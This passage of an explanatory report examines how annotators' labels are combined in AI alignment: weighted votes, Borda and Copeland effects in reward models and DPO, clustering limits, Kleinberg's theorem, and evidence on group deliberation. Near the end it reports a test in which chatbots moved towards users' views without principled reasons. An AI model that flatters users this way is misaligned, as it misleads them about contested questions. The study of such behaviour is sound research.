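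A plain majority vote counts a careless annotator as heavily as a careful one. If a team knew each annotator's probability *p* of being right, it could do better by weighting the votes. The standard weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, and zero for someone who guesses. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

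Annotation teams rarely know how reliable anyone is, because they would need the right answers to find out. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the answers and the annotators' error rates together:

1. Begin with provisional answers, for example from a majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers, and work out how often that person gives each label when each answer is true.
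3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This works well when people differ in care or skill. It works less well for someone like Amira, the annotator in Nairobi who objected that all the evidence about rent control was American. Suppose she and four colleagues label 100 answers "biased" or "acceptable". Her colleagues object only to loaded language, which they find in ten answers. Amira objects to those ten and to 30 more that cite only American evidence.

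The majority vote marks ten answers as biased and 90 as acceptable. By that standard, Amira has called 30 of the 90 acceptable answers biased, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Suppose each colleague catches nine of the ten biased answers and raises one false alarm among the 90, a rate of about 1%. A colleague's "biased" label then multiplies the odds that the answer really is biased by 81 (90% divided by 1.1%), while Amira's multiplies them by three (100% divided by 33%). On the 30 disputed answers, her label cannot outweigh four others, so the first estimate stays the same in the next round.

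Amira might give exactly the same labels a month later, which a careless annotator would not, but the calculation doesn't use that consistency. It measures reliability as agreement with an answer inferred from everyone's labels. It does distinguish her from someone who clicks "biased" at random a third of the time, whose label would not change the odds. But it treats her as a strict rater applying her colleagues' standard, when she is applying her own.

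The method's estimates can match a minority's answers. For example, if two annotators always agree with each other and three others label almost at random, the estimates can settle on the pair's answers. This is more likely when the people who hold the minority view are consistent and label the same items.

Newer alignment methods also estimate how reliable each annotator is. On a preference dataset with 227 annotators, *RE-PO* (2025) identified a "high-reliability majority" and gave less weight to a tail of others. A Llama model trained this way won 44.4% of its comparisons on an automatic benchmark, up from 39.3% with ordinary training. Since another language model judged those comparisons, the improvement can't show whether the people in the tail were careless or held minority views.

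### Pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

Developers can also skip the vote, pool everyone's comparisons and fit a reward model to them, but this still aggregates the annotators' preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning when a random annotator compares it with another answer.

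Suppose five annotators compare three answers, A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures, with C's score fixed at zero, gives A a score of 1.24 and B 1.55. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

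This happens because one score per answer has to account for all of that answer's comparisons. The best fit is the one at which each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \operatorname*{average}_{z}\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y - r_z)}}$$

A higher score *r* always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score.

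In this example, pooling treats the minority better than a vote would. The two dissenters get their first choice, and the other three get their second. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Borda count favours widely acceptable answers and penalises divisive ones. They also report the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. An answer that a small group loves and most people dislike does badly.

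With only two answers, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from users' comparisons of its answers. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, which saves most users a moment, but a few may miss out on aid they need to afford college. The comparisons record which answer each person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out from such comparisons alone which answer has the highest average benefit, even with unlimited data.

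With only one comparison per annotator, researchers can't distinguish a pool of indifferent people from one that is firmly split. Halpern and colleagues explain that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. This is a practical reason to store an anonymous identifier with each label, because otherwise nobody can tell which comparisons came from the same person.

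A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. The three who like A best could report that they prefer C to B. B's Borda count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. A paid worker who sees random pairs has little reason to do this, but an organised group that cares about an issue might try it.

### Different questions in one pool

Pooling can also combine labels collected for different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then had the models score pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher 4% of the time,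 compared with 52% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

They then trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range was wider where the two criteria conflicted, although nobody had told the models there were two criteria. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the best of these models preferred the harmful reply only 13% of the time, while its accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell from 68% to 66%.

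Software can therefore detect that labels conflict without knowing what the annotators meant. In this case the researchers already knew, because the instructions had been different. If annotators had interpreted one instruction in two ways without saying so, a wide range would have shown that something was wrong, but someone would still have had to find the cause.

### How preparation of the data changes the winner

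Researchers have since extended the Borda result and found that it is sensitive to how developers prepare the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that it also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular technique that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under DPO, answers with higher Borda counts rise more in probability relative to the model before training.

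Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example above, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first instead of B, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Keeping all the labels doesn't guarantee that the scores will reflect disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every individual label scored two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed.

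The result also depends on which answers annotators compare. B wins in the example partly because it is also compared with C, which it beats. If C made up less than a fifth of the answers that annotators saw, A would overtake B. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this effect in a related training method. They prove that in some cases sampling alone can put the answer that majorities prefer in any position except last. Chatbots tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases can affect the scores, even though it carries no information about what people want.

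*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that, in the ideal case, if every annotator prefers the safe option to the unsafe one, the reward model scores the safe option higher. But real reward models cannot score each answer separately, because they have to generalise to new ones. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the opposite order to the one every annotator chose. This happens when the weights that best fit the other comparisons give the wrong order for that pair.

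*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the chatbot's probabilities before training as part of the voting rule. It uses CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people on average ranked four answers to each of 1,399 prompts. For one prompt, adding a person who ranked an answer *first* lowered that answer's probability after DPO from 87% to 27%. This is possible because the added person also ranks the remaining answers against each other, which can strengthen a rival.

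One extra person usually made little difference. But among the prompts where one person could change an answer's probability by at least one percentage point, between 14% and 20% had a reversal of this kind or its mirror image at the usual training setting. Taking part can therefore occasionally backfire for someone with a minority view. The reversals became negligible when the researchers assumed that the chatbot had started with equal probabilities for all four answers.

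### Majorities that contradict each other

Voting has a further problem when the questions are logically connected. Suppose three annotators agree that an answer is misleading if and only if it makes a disputed claim and presents that claim as settled.

| Annotator | Makes a disputed claim? | Presents it as settled? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
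| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each of the three annotators judges the answer consistently, but majority voting produces an inconsistent result. They vote two to one on each point that the answer makes a disputed claim, that it presents the claim as settled, and that it isn't misleading.

Legal scholars noticed that this could happen in a court and named it the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives their example of three judges deciding a contract case, and notes that the French mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem in 1837. A group can avoid the paradox by voting on the separate conditions and deducing the conclusion, or by voting on the conclusion alone. Hofer-Szabó, in *Judgment aggregation*, calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. The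 two rules give opposite verdicts in the contract case.

Anyone who builds a rubric from majority labels faces this choice, often without noticing. A developer who asks annotators about each criterion separately and combines the results would penalise the answer, while one who asks for an overall label would not. Discussion might lead Emil or Farah to change their minds, but if they don't, the group still has the same problem.

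Preferences can produce a similar contradiction. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model has to place the answers on a single scale, so it gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, if their preferences can take any form. Real preferences usually have more structure. For example, when people differ only in how strict they are and each prefers answers closer to their own standard, majorities don't form cycles.

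Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single scale. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat in a majority vote. In the cycle above, it would give each answer a third of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for users' average satisfaction, while ordinary reward modelling and DPO can do far worse. However, it does little for minorities. Halpern and colleagues explain that when one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, the method without its usual constraints gives that answer every time, which would be A in the five-person example.

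### What clustering software measures

Clustering can keep several groups, while a majority vote keeps only one label. What clustering preserves depends first on how the software represents the labels, and then on how many groups it is allowed to form.

Label clustering represents each label as an embedding, which is a vector. Developers typically train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer, mixed with texts that don't. They adjust the model until the vectors of matching texts point in similar directions and those of unrelated texts point in different ones. For example, if a model represents "biased" as (4, 3), "one-sided" as (3, 4) and "well sourced" as (−3, 4), the cosine distance is 0.04 between "biased" and "one-sided" and 1 between "biased" and "well sourced". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers,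 and nobody can tell what a label means from any one of them.

An embedding model may place "biased" and "unbiased" close together because people use them in similar sentences, even though annotators who choose one disagree with those who choose the other. Another embedding model may separate them. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantees of methods that treat near-identical answers as duplicates hold only for the chosen embedding and distance measure, so whoever chooses these decides which answers count as close.

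Once the labels or annotators have positions, the software can group them. Besides merging the closest groups step by step, a common method is k-means. The user picks the number of groups, *k*, and the software looks for the grouping that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

where *C*ᵢ is a group and *μ*ᵢ is its centre, the average position of its members. The software starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on where the centres started, so users usually run it several times and keep the best grouping.

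### The person at position 7

Suppose 21 annotators differ only in how strictly they judge a chatbot. Ten are at position 0, ten at 4, and one at 7.

| Number of groups | Grouping | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone together | 103.8 |
| 2 | Position 0; positions 4 and 7 | 8.2 |
| 2 | Positions 0 and 4; position 7 | 80.0 |
| 3 | Position 0; position 4; position 7 | 0 |

With two groups, k-means puts the lone annotator with the ten at position 4, because giving that annotator a separate group would mean merging two large ones. The centre of the combined group is 4.3, so a summary that listed only the group centres would barely show that anyone was at 7. With three groups, the lone annotator gets a separate group and appears in the summary.

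K-means merges the people at position 7 with those at 4 because it is limited to two groups, and 7 is closer to 4 than 4 is to 0. It would do so even with ten people at 7, since that merger gives a total squared distance of 45, compared with 80 for merging the people at 0 and 4. A single person would need to be beyond about 13.4 to get a separate group.

Users often choose *k* by finding the point after which adding groups improves the fit only a little. Going from one group to two removes 92% of the total here, so that rule gives two groups. Another common guide, the silhouette score, compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the next nearest one. The score is slightly higher for three groups (0.95) than for two (0.94). Neither rule shows whether the person at 7 holds a considered minority view or misread the scale.

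A clustering method can set the number of groups without regard to how many views the annotators hold. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators who tend to agree with each other, then take a majority vote within each group. They set the number of groups to the smallest number of labels on any item, so that every item can have a label from each group, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts with at least three labels each, they divided eleven annotators into groups of three, three and five. Their rule would have produced three groups however many views the annotators held. Because they score their results against majority labels, preserving a view that the majority rejected does not improve a model's score.

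Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use k-means for a more limited purpose, to choose varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. They group the examples, pick the one nearest the centre of each group, and leave the interpretation to a person, who says what they think of it.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

It would be convenient if there were a neutral clustering method that made these choices for everyone. In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no method which sorts points into groups using only the distances between them can have all three of these properties:

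- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

A method that always returns two groups lacks richness because it can never return three. Grouping annotators by a fixed distance threshold violates scale invariance. If the software joins annotators who are less than 3.5 apart, the one at position 7 joins those at 4. Doubling every position while keeping the same threshold widens that gap to 6, so the annotator is left alone.

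Any two of the properties are compatible, and some are easy to do without, so the theorem doesn't mean that clustering is arbitrary or that the groups it finds are imaginary. Cosine distance, for example, always lies between 0 and 2, so there is no reason to rescale it, although switching to an embedding model that spreads labels more widely has much the same effect as rescaling. Consistency is also debatable, because it seems reasonable to split a large group if its members all move closer together but gather in two tight clusters. In 2008, Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David showed that similar requirements don't conflict when they apply to a measure of how good a grouping is, instead of to the method that produces it.

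Most sensible methods find the same groups when the groups are large and far apart. In the example, they would all separate the ten people at 0 from the ten at 4. They differ in how they treat the person at 7, so the user's choices matter most for minority views. It makes sense to try several settings, and to look at small groups and isolated people before merging them.

A group of people in discussion can avoid the theorem's limits because they can use reasons as well as distances. They still have to decide how finely to divide things, and they can't derive the right number of divisions from a theorem. CALMA's two groups ended with six axes and eleven.

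### The case for counting and sorting

Voting and clustering take much less of annotators' time than discussion. If five annotators label 10,000 answers and each label takes 30 seconds, the work takes about 417 hours. If the five instead discussed each answer for ten minutes, it would take more than 8,300 hours. Clustering can also make it practical to model disagreement, because it allows a few models of groups to replace a separate model of each person. Belay and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset with more than 8,000 annotators, for which individual models would be impractical.

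Majority voting and clustering are both repeatable. The same labels and tie-breaking rule always give the same majority, and k-means gives the same groups if the embedding model, the number of groups and the starting centres stay fixed. A second discussion among the same people might go differently if someone else spoke first.

Majority voting and clustering are open to audit because they are repeatable. Anyone with the individual labels can recount them under another rule, try another number of groups, or check whether one annotator changed the result. Holliday and colleagues found their reversals by removing one person at a time from hundreds of sets of rankings. Nobody can rerun a conversation with one participant removed. But an audit can't show what people meant by their labels.

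Majority voting can also be defended as a fair way to settle value questions, even by people who think those questions have no correct answers. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

People who label alone are free of pressure from other participants. They don't have to speak well, interrupt anyone or disagree with a senior colleague, and their labels can stay anonymous. The annotators in Rizvi's study made finer distinctions alone than together. Counting the votes discards such distinctions, though, unless the team also stores the individual labels.

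## Arguments for and against settling meaning by discussion

Voting and clustering both start from finished labels. The argument for discussion is that a label leaves out the annotator's reason, which a developer often needs to interpret the label. Some political theorists add that discussion can make a later vote more coherent even if nobody changes sides. Most objections concern how discussion works in practice.

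### What a reason adds to a label

Suppose an evaluator spots a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues see nothing wrong. If everyone works alone and the majority decides, her label looks like an outlier and is discarded, but if she explains it, the others can check whether she is right. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give this example in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They call the danger perspectival homogenization, which happens when some step in development removes or weakens relevant disagreement without good justification. Majority voting can cause it, as can recruiting annotators who all think alike.

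The privacy question has a correct answer, which matters to Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument. They think disagreement is evidence as well as a matter of fairness, while many researchers assume it deserves attention only in subjective tasks, for the sake of fairness. Fazelpour and Fleisher consider it evidence especially when a task is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge that comes from particular experience, such as labelling clinical data or testing a model for biosecurity risks. They expect differences in background to matter little in routine work.

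Discussion is useful partly because arguing brings out more evidence and exposes flaws. A person who denies a claim expects the other side to defend it and has to defend the denial in turn, and each side looks harder for flaws in the other's case. The reasons people give also help to decide how much a judgment should count. A label based on a misreading deserves less weight, and a conclusion that several people reached by different routes deserves more weight than one they all reached in the same way.

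Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, to decide whose disagreement to seek out. The theory holds that people who have reflected on and resisted a form of oppression together can recognise things that others miss. Belonging to the affected group makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so hiring more annotators from that group may not supply the missing knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher instead recommend working with community experts and advocacy organisations, although someone then has to choose the organisations.

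These arguments support collecting annotators' reasons more clearly than holding meetings. Fazelpour and Fleisher themselves suggest that annotators could write justifications, or read those of people who disagreed with them. Their case also rests on research about groups in general, not on a test with annotators. And if Oesterling and colleagues are right that people often misreport how they reached a judgment, some of the reasons annotators give will be plausible explanations they came up with afterwards.

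### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

The claim about voting depends on meta-agreement, which means seeing an issue in terms of the same dimension, such as cost against environmental protection. *Two Concepts of Agreement*, by the philosopher Christian List (2002), describes it this way. Meta-agreement helps with voting because of a result about single-peaked preferences that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit one left-to-right order in which each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats or ties with every other option.

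With three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, preferences are single-peaked if at least one option is nobody's last choice. That option goes in the middle of the ordering.

Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ines rank three chatbot answers about rent control. The "one-sided" answer gives only the view most economists hold, the "weighted" answer adds a paragraph on the tenants' case, and the "equal" answer gives both views the same space.

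| Annotator | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | One-sided, weighted, equal | One-sided, weighted, equal |
| Hugo | Weighted, equal, one-sided | Weighted, equal, one-sided |
| Ines | Equal, one-sided, weighted | Equal, weighted, one-sided |

Before the discussion, two of the three people prefer the one-sided answer to the weighted one, two prefer the weighted answer to the equal one, and two prefer the equal answer to the one-sided one. Every answer is somebody's last choice, so no left-to-right ordering of the answers fits all three rankings. Ines explains that she put the weighted answer last because it was clumsily written. The others reply that an editor can fix the prose, and that what matters is how much space the tenants' case should get. On that question, the weighted answer is closer to her favourite than the one-sided answer is, so she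 swaps her second and third choices. The weighted answer now beats each of the others by two to one, and all three people have kept their favourites.

Ines might have had a better reason for her original ranking, though. She might think that readers will mistake the weighted answer for a balanced one, which makes it worse than an openly one-sided answer. Her ranking would then express a considered minority view about candour, and the cycle would end only if the group talked her out of it. The end of a cycle therefore doesn't prove that the discussion was good.

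List divides the process into three steps. People choose a dimension, agree where each option lies on it, and rank the options accordingly. He expects choosing the dimension to be the hardest step because it often requires agreement about values. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, are hopeful that discussion can help people agree on a dimension. They reason that people who have to justify their preferences to others will look for considerations that the others recognise.

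### The test on deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, and spends a weekend in moderated small groups and question sessions with experts. Participants then answer the same questions again. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used nine such polls, covering 13 issues, to see whether preferences became closer to single-peaked.

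For each issue, they found the left-to-right order of options that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated the share of people it fitted. If nobody ranks options as tied, that share cannot fall below two thirds with three options or one third with four. The share rose by ten percentage points on average. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, was in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

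First choices became more concentrated for only four of the 13 issues, so people did not generally come to want the same thing. In one Texas poll about electricity, the most popular option's share of first choices fell from 72% to 35%, yet the share of people whose preferences fitted a common order rose from 37% to 50%.

The New Haven poll gives some evidence that the discussions themselves caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came while that half was discussing it. The increases were also larger among participants who ended up knowing more about the issue, which suggests that people were learning and not just copying politicians they liked.

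However, there was no average increase on the issues that had already received a lot of public attention, which were the British monarchy, the Australian head of state and the airport. Among the less knowledgeable participants, the share who fitted a common order even fell by 11 points on these issues. Annotators who judge answers about immigration or religion are probably more like these participants than like Texans who had never thought about electricity planning, and few annotation projects can offer them a weekend with experts.

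Discussion may also bring little practical benefit to voting, since *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) reports that majority cycles seem to be rare even without it. For value annotation, a shared dimension is useful mainly because it can become an axis. CALMA's participants tried to identify such axes before anyone decided where on them a model should sit. But each group ended with several axes, and Black's theorem applies only to a single dimension, so cycles can return when people weigh the axes differently.

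### How much meta-agreement demands

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, doubt that meta-agreement is as modest a requirement as it sounds. If a group agrees to judge policies by productivity, everyone should rank the policies in the same order, so the group has reached full agreement. To disagree along a single dimension, people need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness. They must also agree that more of one means less of the other, and on the facts about each policy.

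Using "balance" as an axis for a chatbot has the same difficulty, because hardly anyone asks for an unbalanced answer. Gita might say that giving both sides equal space makes an answer less accurate about what economists think, while Ines might deny any such trade-off. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement can be even harder to reach than ordinary agreement, and that it leaves little room for pluralism.

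Their argument is strong against expecting everyone to adopt one dimension, but discussion can still be useful if only some people do. List cites calculations in which majorities are likely to be consistent when 75% of people, or even fewer, fit a common order. An annotation team also doesn't have to make people choose one dimension. If Ines cares about candour and Gita about accuracy, the team can record both as separate dimensions, which loses the guarantee against cycles but keeps what each of them meant.

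### Groups that become more extreme

Discussion can also move people for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) reviews decades of experiments in which discussion moved groups further in the direction they already leaned. In an early study, graduate students judged how much risk a person should accept, for example in leaving a secure job for a new company. Twelve of the 13 groups chose riskier options together than their members had typically chosen alone. When members gave their private opinions afterwards, 39% had shifted towards risk, 16% towards caution, and 45% hadn't moved. In later experiments, groups that started out cautious became more cautious.

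Sunstein gives two explanations for why discussion makes groups more extreme. People want others in the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they hear where everyone else stands. And a group that leans one way will mostly produce arguments for that side. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of a forecast on a scale from zero to eight. If the median starts at six, the group usually settles on seven, and if it starts at three, the group usually settles on two.

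A group of annotators that finds an answer slightly biased may therefore end a discussion with a much broader definition of "bias". This may be why Rizvi's annotators chose harsher labels as a group, although the simpler labelling scheme could also explain it. Some shifts are improvements, since people may have heard a good argument. But if the group's starting position is enough to predict the direction of the shift, the shift is poor evidence that the new definition is better.

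Recording labels before the discussion reveals such a shift but doesn't prevent it. Mixed groups and balanced materials do more to prevent it. Sunstein notes that deliberative polls don't systematically polarize, and attributes this to the materials, which supply arguments that participants might not have raised. List adds that researchers have seen polarization mainly in groups of like-minded people. These measures work well when organisers can recruit a varied group and know the main arguments in advance. They work less well for a project like CALMA, which deliberately avoids suggesting values to participants.

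### Facts that only one person knows

An annotator may be the only person in a group who recognises a veiled insult or knows how a law works in Kenya. Discussion could bring out such knowledge, but *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed how easily it can fail to do so. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. When everyone read all the facts, 15 of 18 groups chose A.

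In other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Between them, the four students still had all eight good points, and the researchers had warned them that others might know different things. Only seven of these 38 groups chose A. Support for A fell slightly during the discussions, and students remembered more good points about the winner afterwards, most of which they had all read before the discussion.

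Stasser and Titus explain that a fact known to four people has four chances of coming up, and that people tend to mention facts that favour their current choice. The unmentioned facts can be the important ones. In Winquist and Larson's experiment (*Information pooling*, 1998), groups spent more time discussing facts everyone knew, but only the discussion of facts known to a single member affected the quality of their decisions.

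A common remedy is to have people write down what they know first. The psychology blog post *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* cites a research review as showing that recalling information before a meeting makes people more likely to mention facts that only they know. However, Stasser and Titus's students had already privately recorded their preferences and listed everything they could remember about each candidate before they met. Notes probably help more if the others can read them. CALMA's shared whiteboard and its rule that each person presents their own attributes are better safeguards than a private form, but neither guarantees that anyone will take up an unfamiliar point.

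Allies may also matter. The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts all happened to begin with at least two supporters of A. Sunstein describes a similar pattern in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often repeated an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after hearing others give it. When one other person answered correctly, these errors fell by three quarters. The comparison is loose because Asch's participants exchanged no reasons. Still, it would be sensible to recruit at least two people with any background that matters to the task.

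### Whose way of speaking carries weight

Discussion can be unfair even when people share everything they know. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that groups give more credit to people who already seem reasonable and authoritative. She cited research on American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to argue for what everyone should do.

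In the 1990s, the philosopher Iris Marion Young made the related criticism that groups often mistake calm, general, orderly argument for good reasoning, when it is a style that some people learn at school and at work. She wanted storytelling, rhetoric and everyday courtesies to count as legitimate ways to communicate. For example, an annotator who says that an answer reminded her of how a landlord once spoke to her has given a reason, even if she can't state the rule that the chatbot broke.

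Organisers can respond by holding separate sessions for people whom a larger group might talk over, as STELA did for each of its four communities. In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), Sunstein describes discussion among like-minded people as a possible source of social fragmentation and a safeguard against injustice. In *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, he reports a Colorado experiment that illustrates the danger of fragmentation. After discussion, liberals became more favourable to a treaty on global warming, while conservatives went from mild to strong opposition.

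Separate sessions are therefore good for finding out what a group's members mean but less reliable for measuring how strongly they hold a view, though private ratings collected beforehand can help with that. Someone also has to combine the results of the sessions. If a mixed group does this, the problem of influence returns, and if researchers do it, participants lose control over the wording. Having each group approve the final definition of its own concerns would reduce these problems but require more meetings.

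### Consensus that hides conflict

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe raised a deeper objection around 2000, arguing that every consensus excludes somebody and that presenting it as the outcome of reason makes the exclusion harder to challenge. She thought citizens of a democracy should share a commitment to liberty and equality but expected them to fight over what those words mean. If she is right, a group cannot settle the meaning of "bias" before addressing the conflict over values, because choosing the definition is part of that conflict. Oesterling and colleagues admit that clarifying a policy often requires a moral choice, which supports this conclusion.

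Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) reply that even theorists who prize conflict need some test of what counts as an acceptable contribution to debate, and that this need allows for agreement at a higher level. Their point is fair, but people who agree on such a test may still define "bias" differently.

A better answer is to let a discussion end in recorded disagreement. The annotators would write down each definition that still has support, the reasons for it and how many people hold it, along with an example on which the definitions give different results. Fazelpour and Fleisher likewise want documentation to preserve the reasoning behind competing views. They add that a chatbot should give views equal space when they are equally well justified, but present them more proportionally when there is a justified consensus.

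This deals with much of Mouffe's objection, since the losing side remains visible and can reopen the question. It also requires organisers to stop treating agreement as the measure of success, because a facilitator who has to deliver a list of axes by a deadline will be tempted to choose wording vague enough for everyone to agree to.

Recorded disagreement would also help chatbots bring differences in values to the surface within a conversation, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) propose in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They argue that a model can represent many values across all its conversations and still tell each user what that user already believes. They want a chatbot to acknowledge that its view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason, not because the user insists. They also warn that a user and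 a chatbot can mean different things by "fairness". CALMA found the same problem with "bias".

In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, both tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions, and they scored poorly on whether they had a principled basis for changing position. The test concerned chatbots talking to users, so it isn't evidence about how annotators should talk to each other. But developers who keep only the winning label don't record which questions are contested or why, so they would need to get that information elsewhere before they could train a model to mention it. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that someone also has to decide which reasons count as principled, and that people will disagree about that too.

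## What reanalyses of annotated datasets show about voting and clustering

When a dataset keeps each annotator's labels, researchers can check what a majority vote removes and whether another method would have kept it. They have mostly done this with datasets on hate speech, sexism or toxicity. The annotators nearly always chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas CALMA's participants wrote their own, so the results are only indirect evidence about CALMA's conclusion.

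### Where annotators disagree about hate speech

In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that at least one worker dissented on 48.7% of the posts used for training.

The test set had 950 contested posts. On 405 of them (42.6%), the workers chose only the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". They all thought these posts were harmful, so the vote settled only how harmful they were.

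Muhumuza and colleagues see this as evidence that disagreement concentrates at the line between offence and hatred. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because on the other 57% of contested posts at least one worker chose "normal". Their statistical test concerns a different pattern, which is that workers disagreed about 68% of the posts that the majority labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. Some of this difference would appear on any scale with a middle option, because a worker who rejects "offensive" can choose either "normal" or "hate speech".

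### Is the disagreement just carelessness?

The highlighted words give some idea of whether the dissenters had read the posts properly. For two sets of words *A* and *B*, Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one worker highlights four words and another highlights three of those plus a fifth, they share three of the five highlighted words, so the overlap is 0.6.

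Among pairs of workers who gave a borderline post different labels, 73% had an overlap of at least 0.3 in the words they highlighted, and 58% had an overlap above 0.5. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much (0.59) as pairs who chose the same one (0.57).

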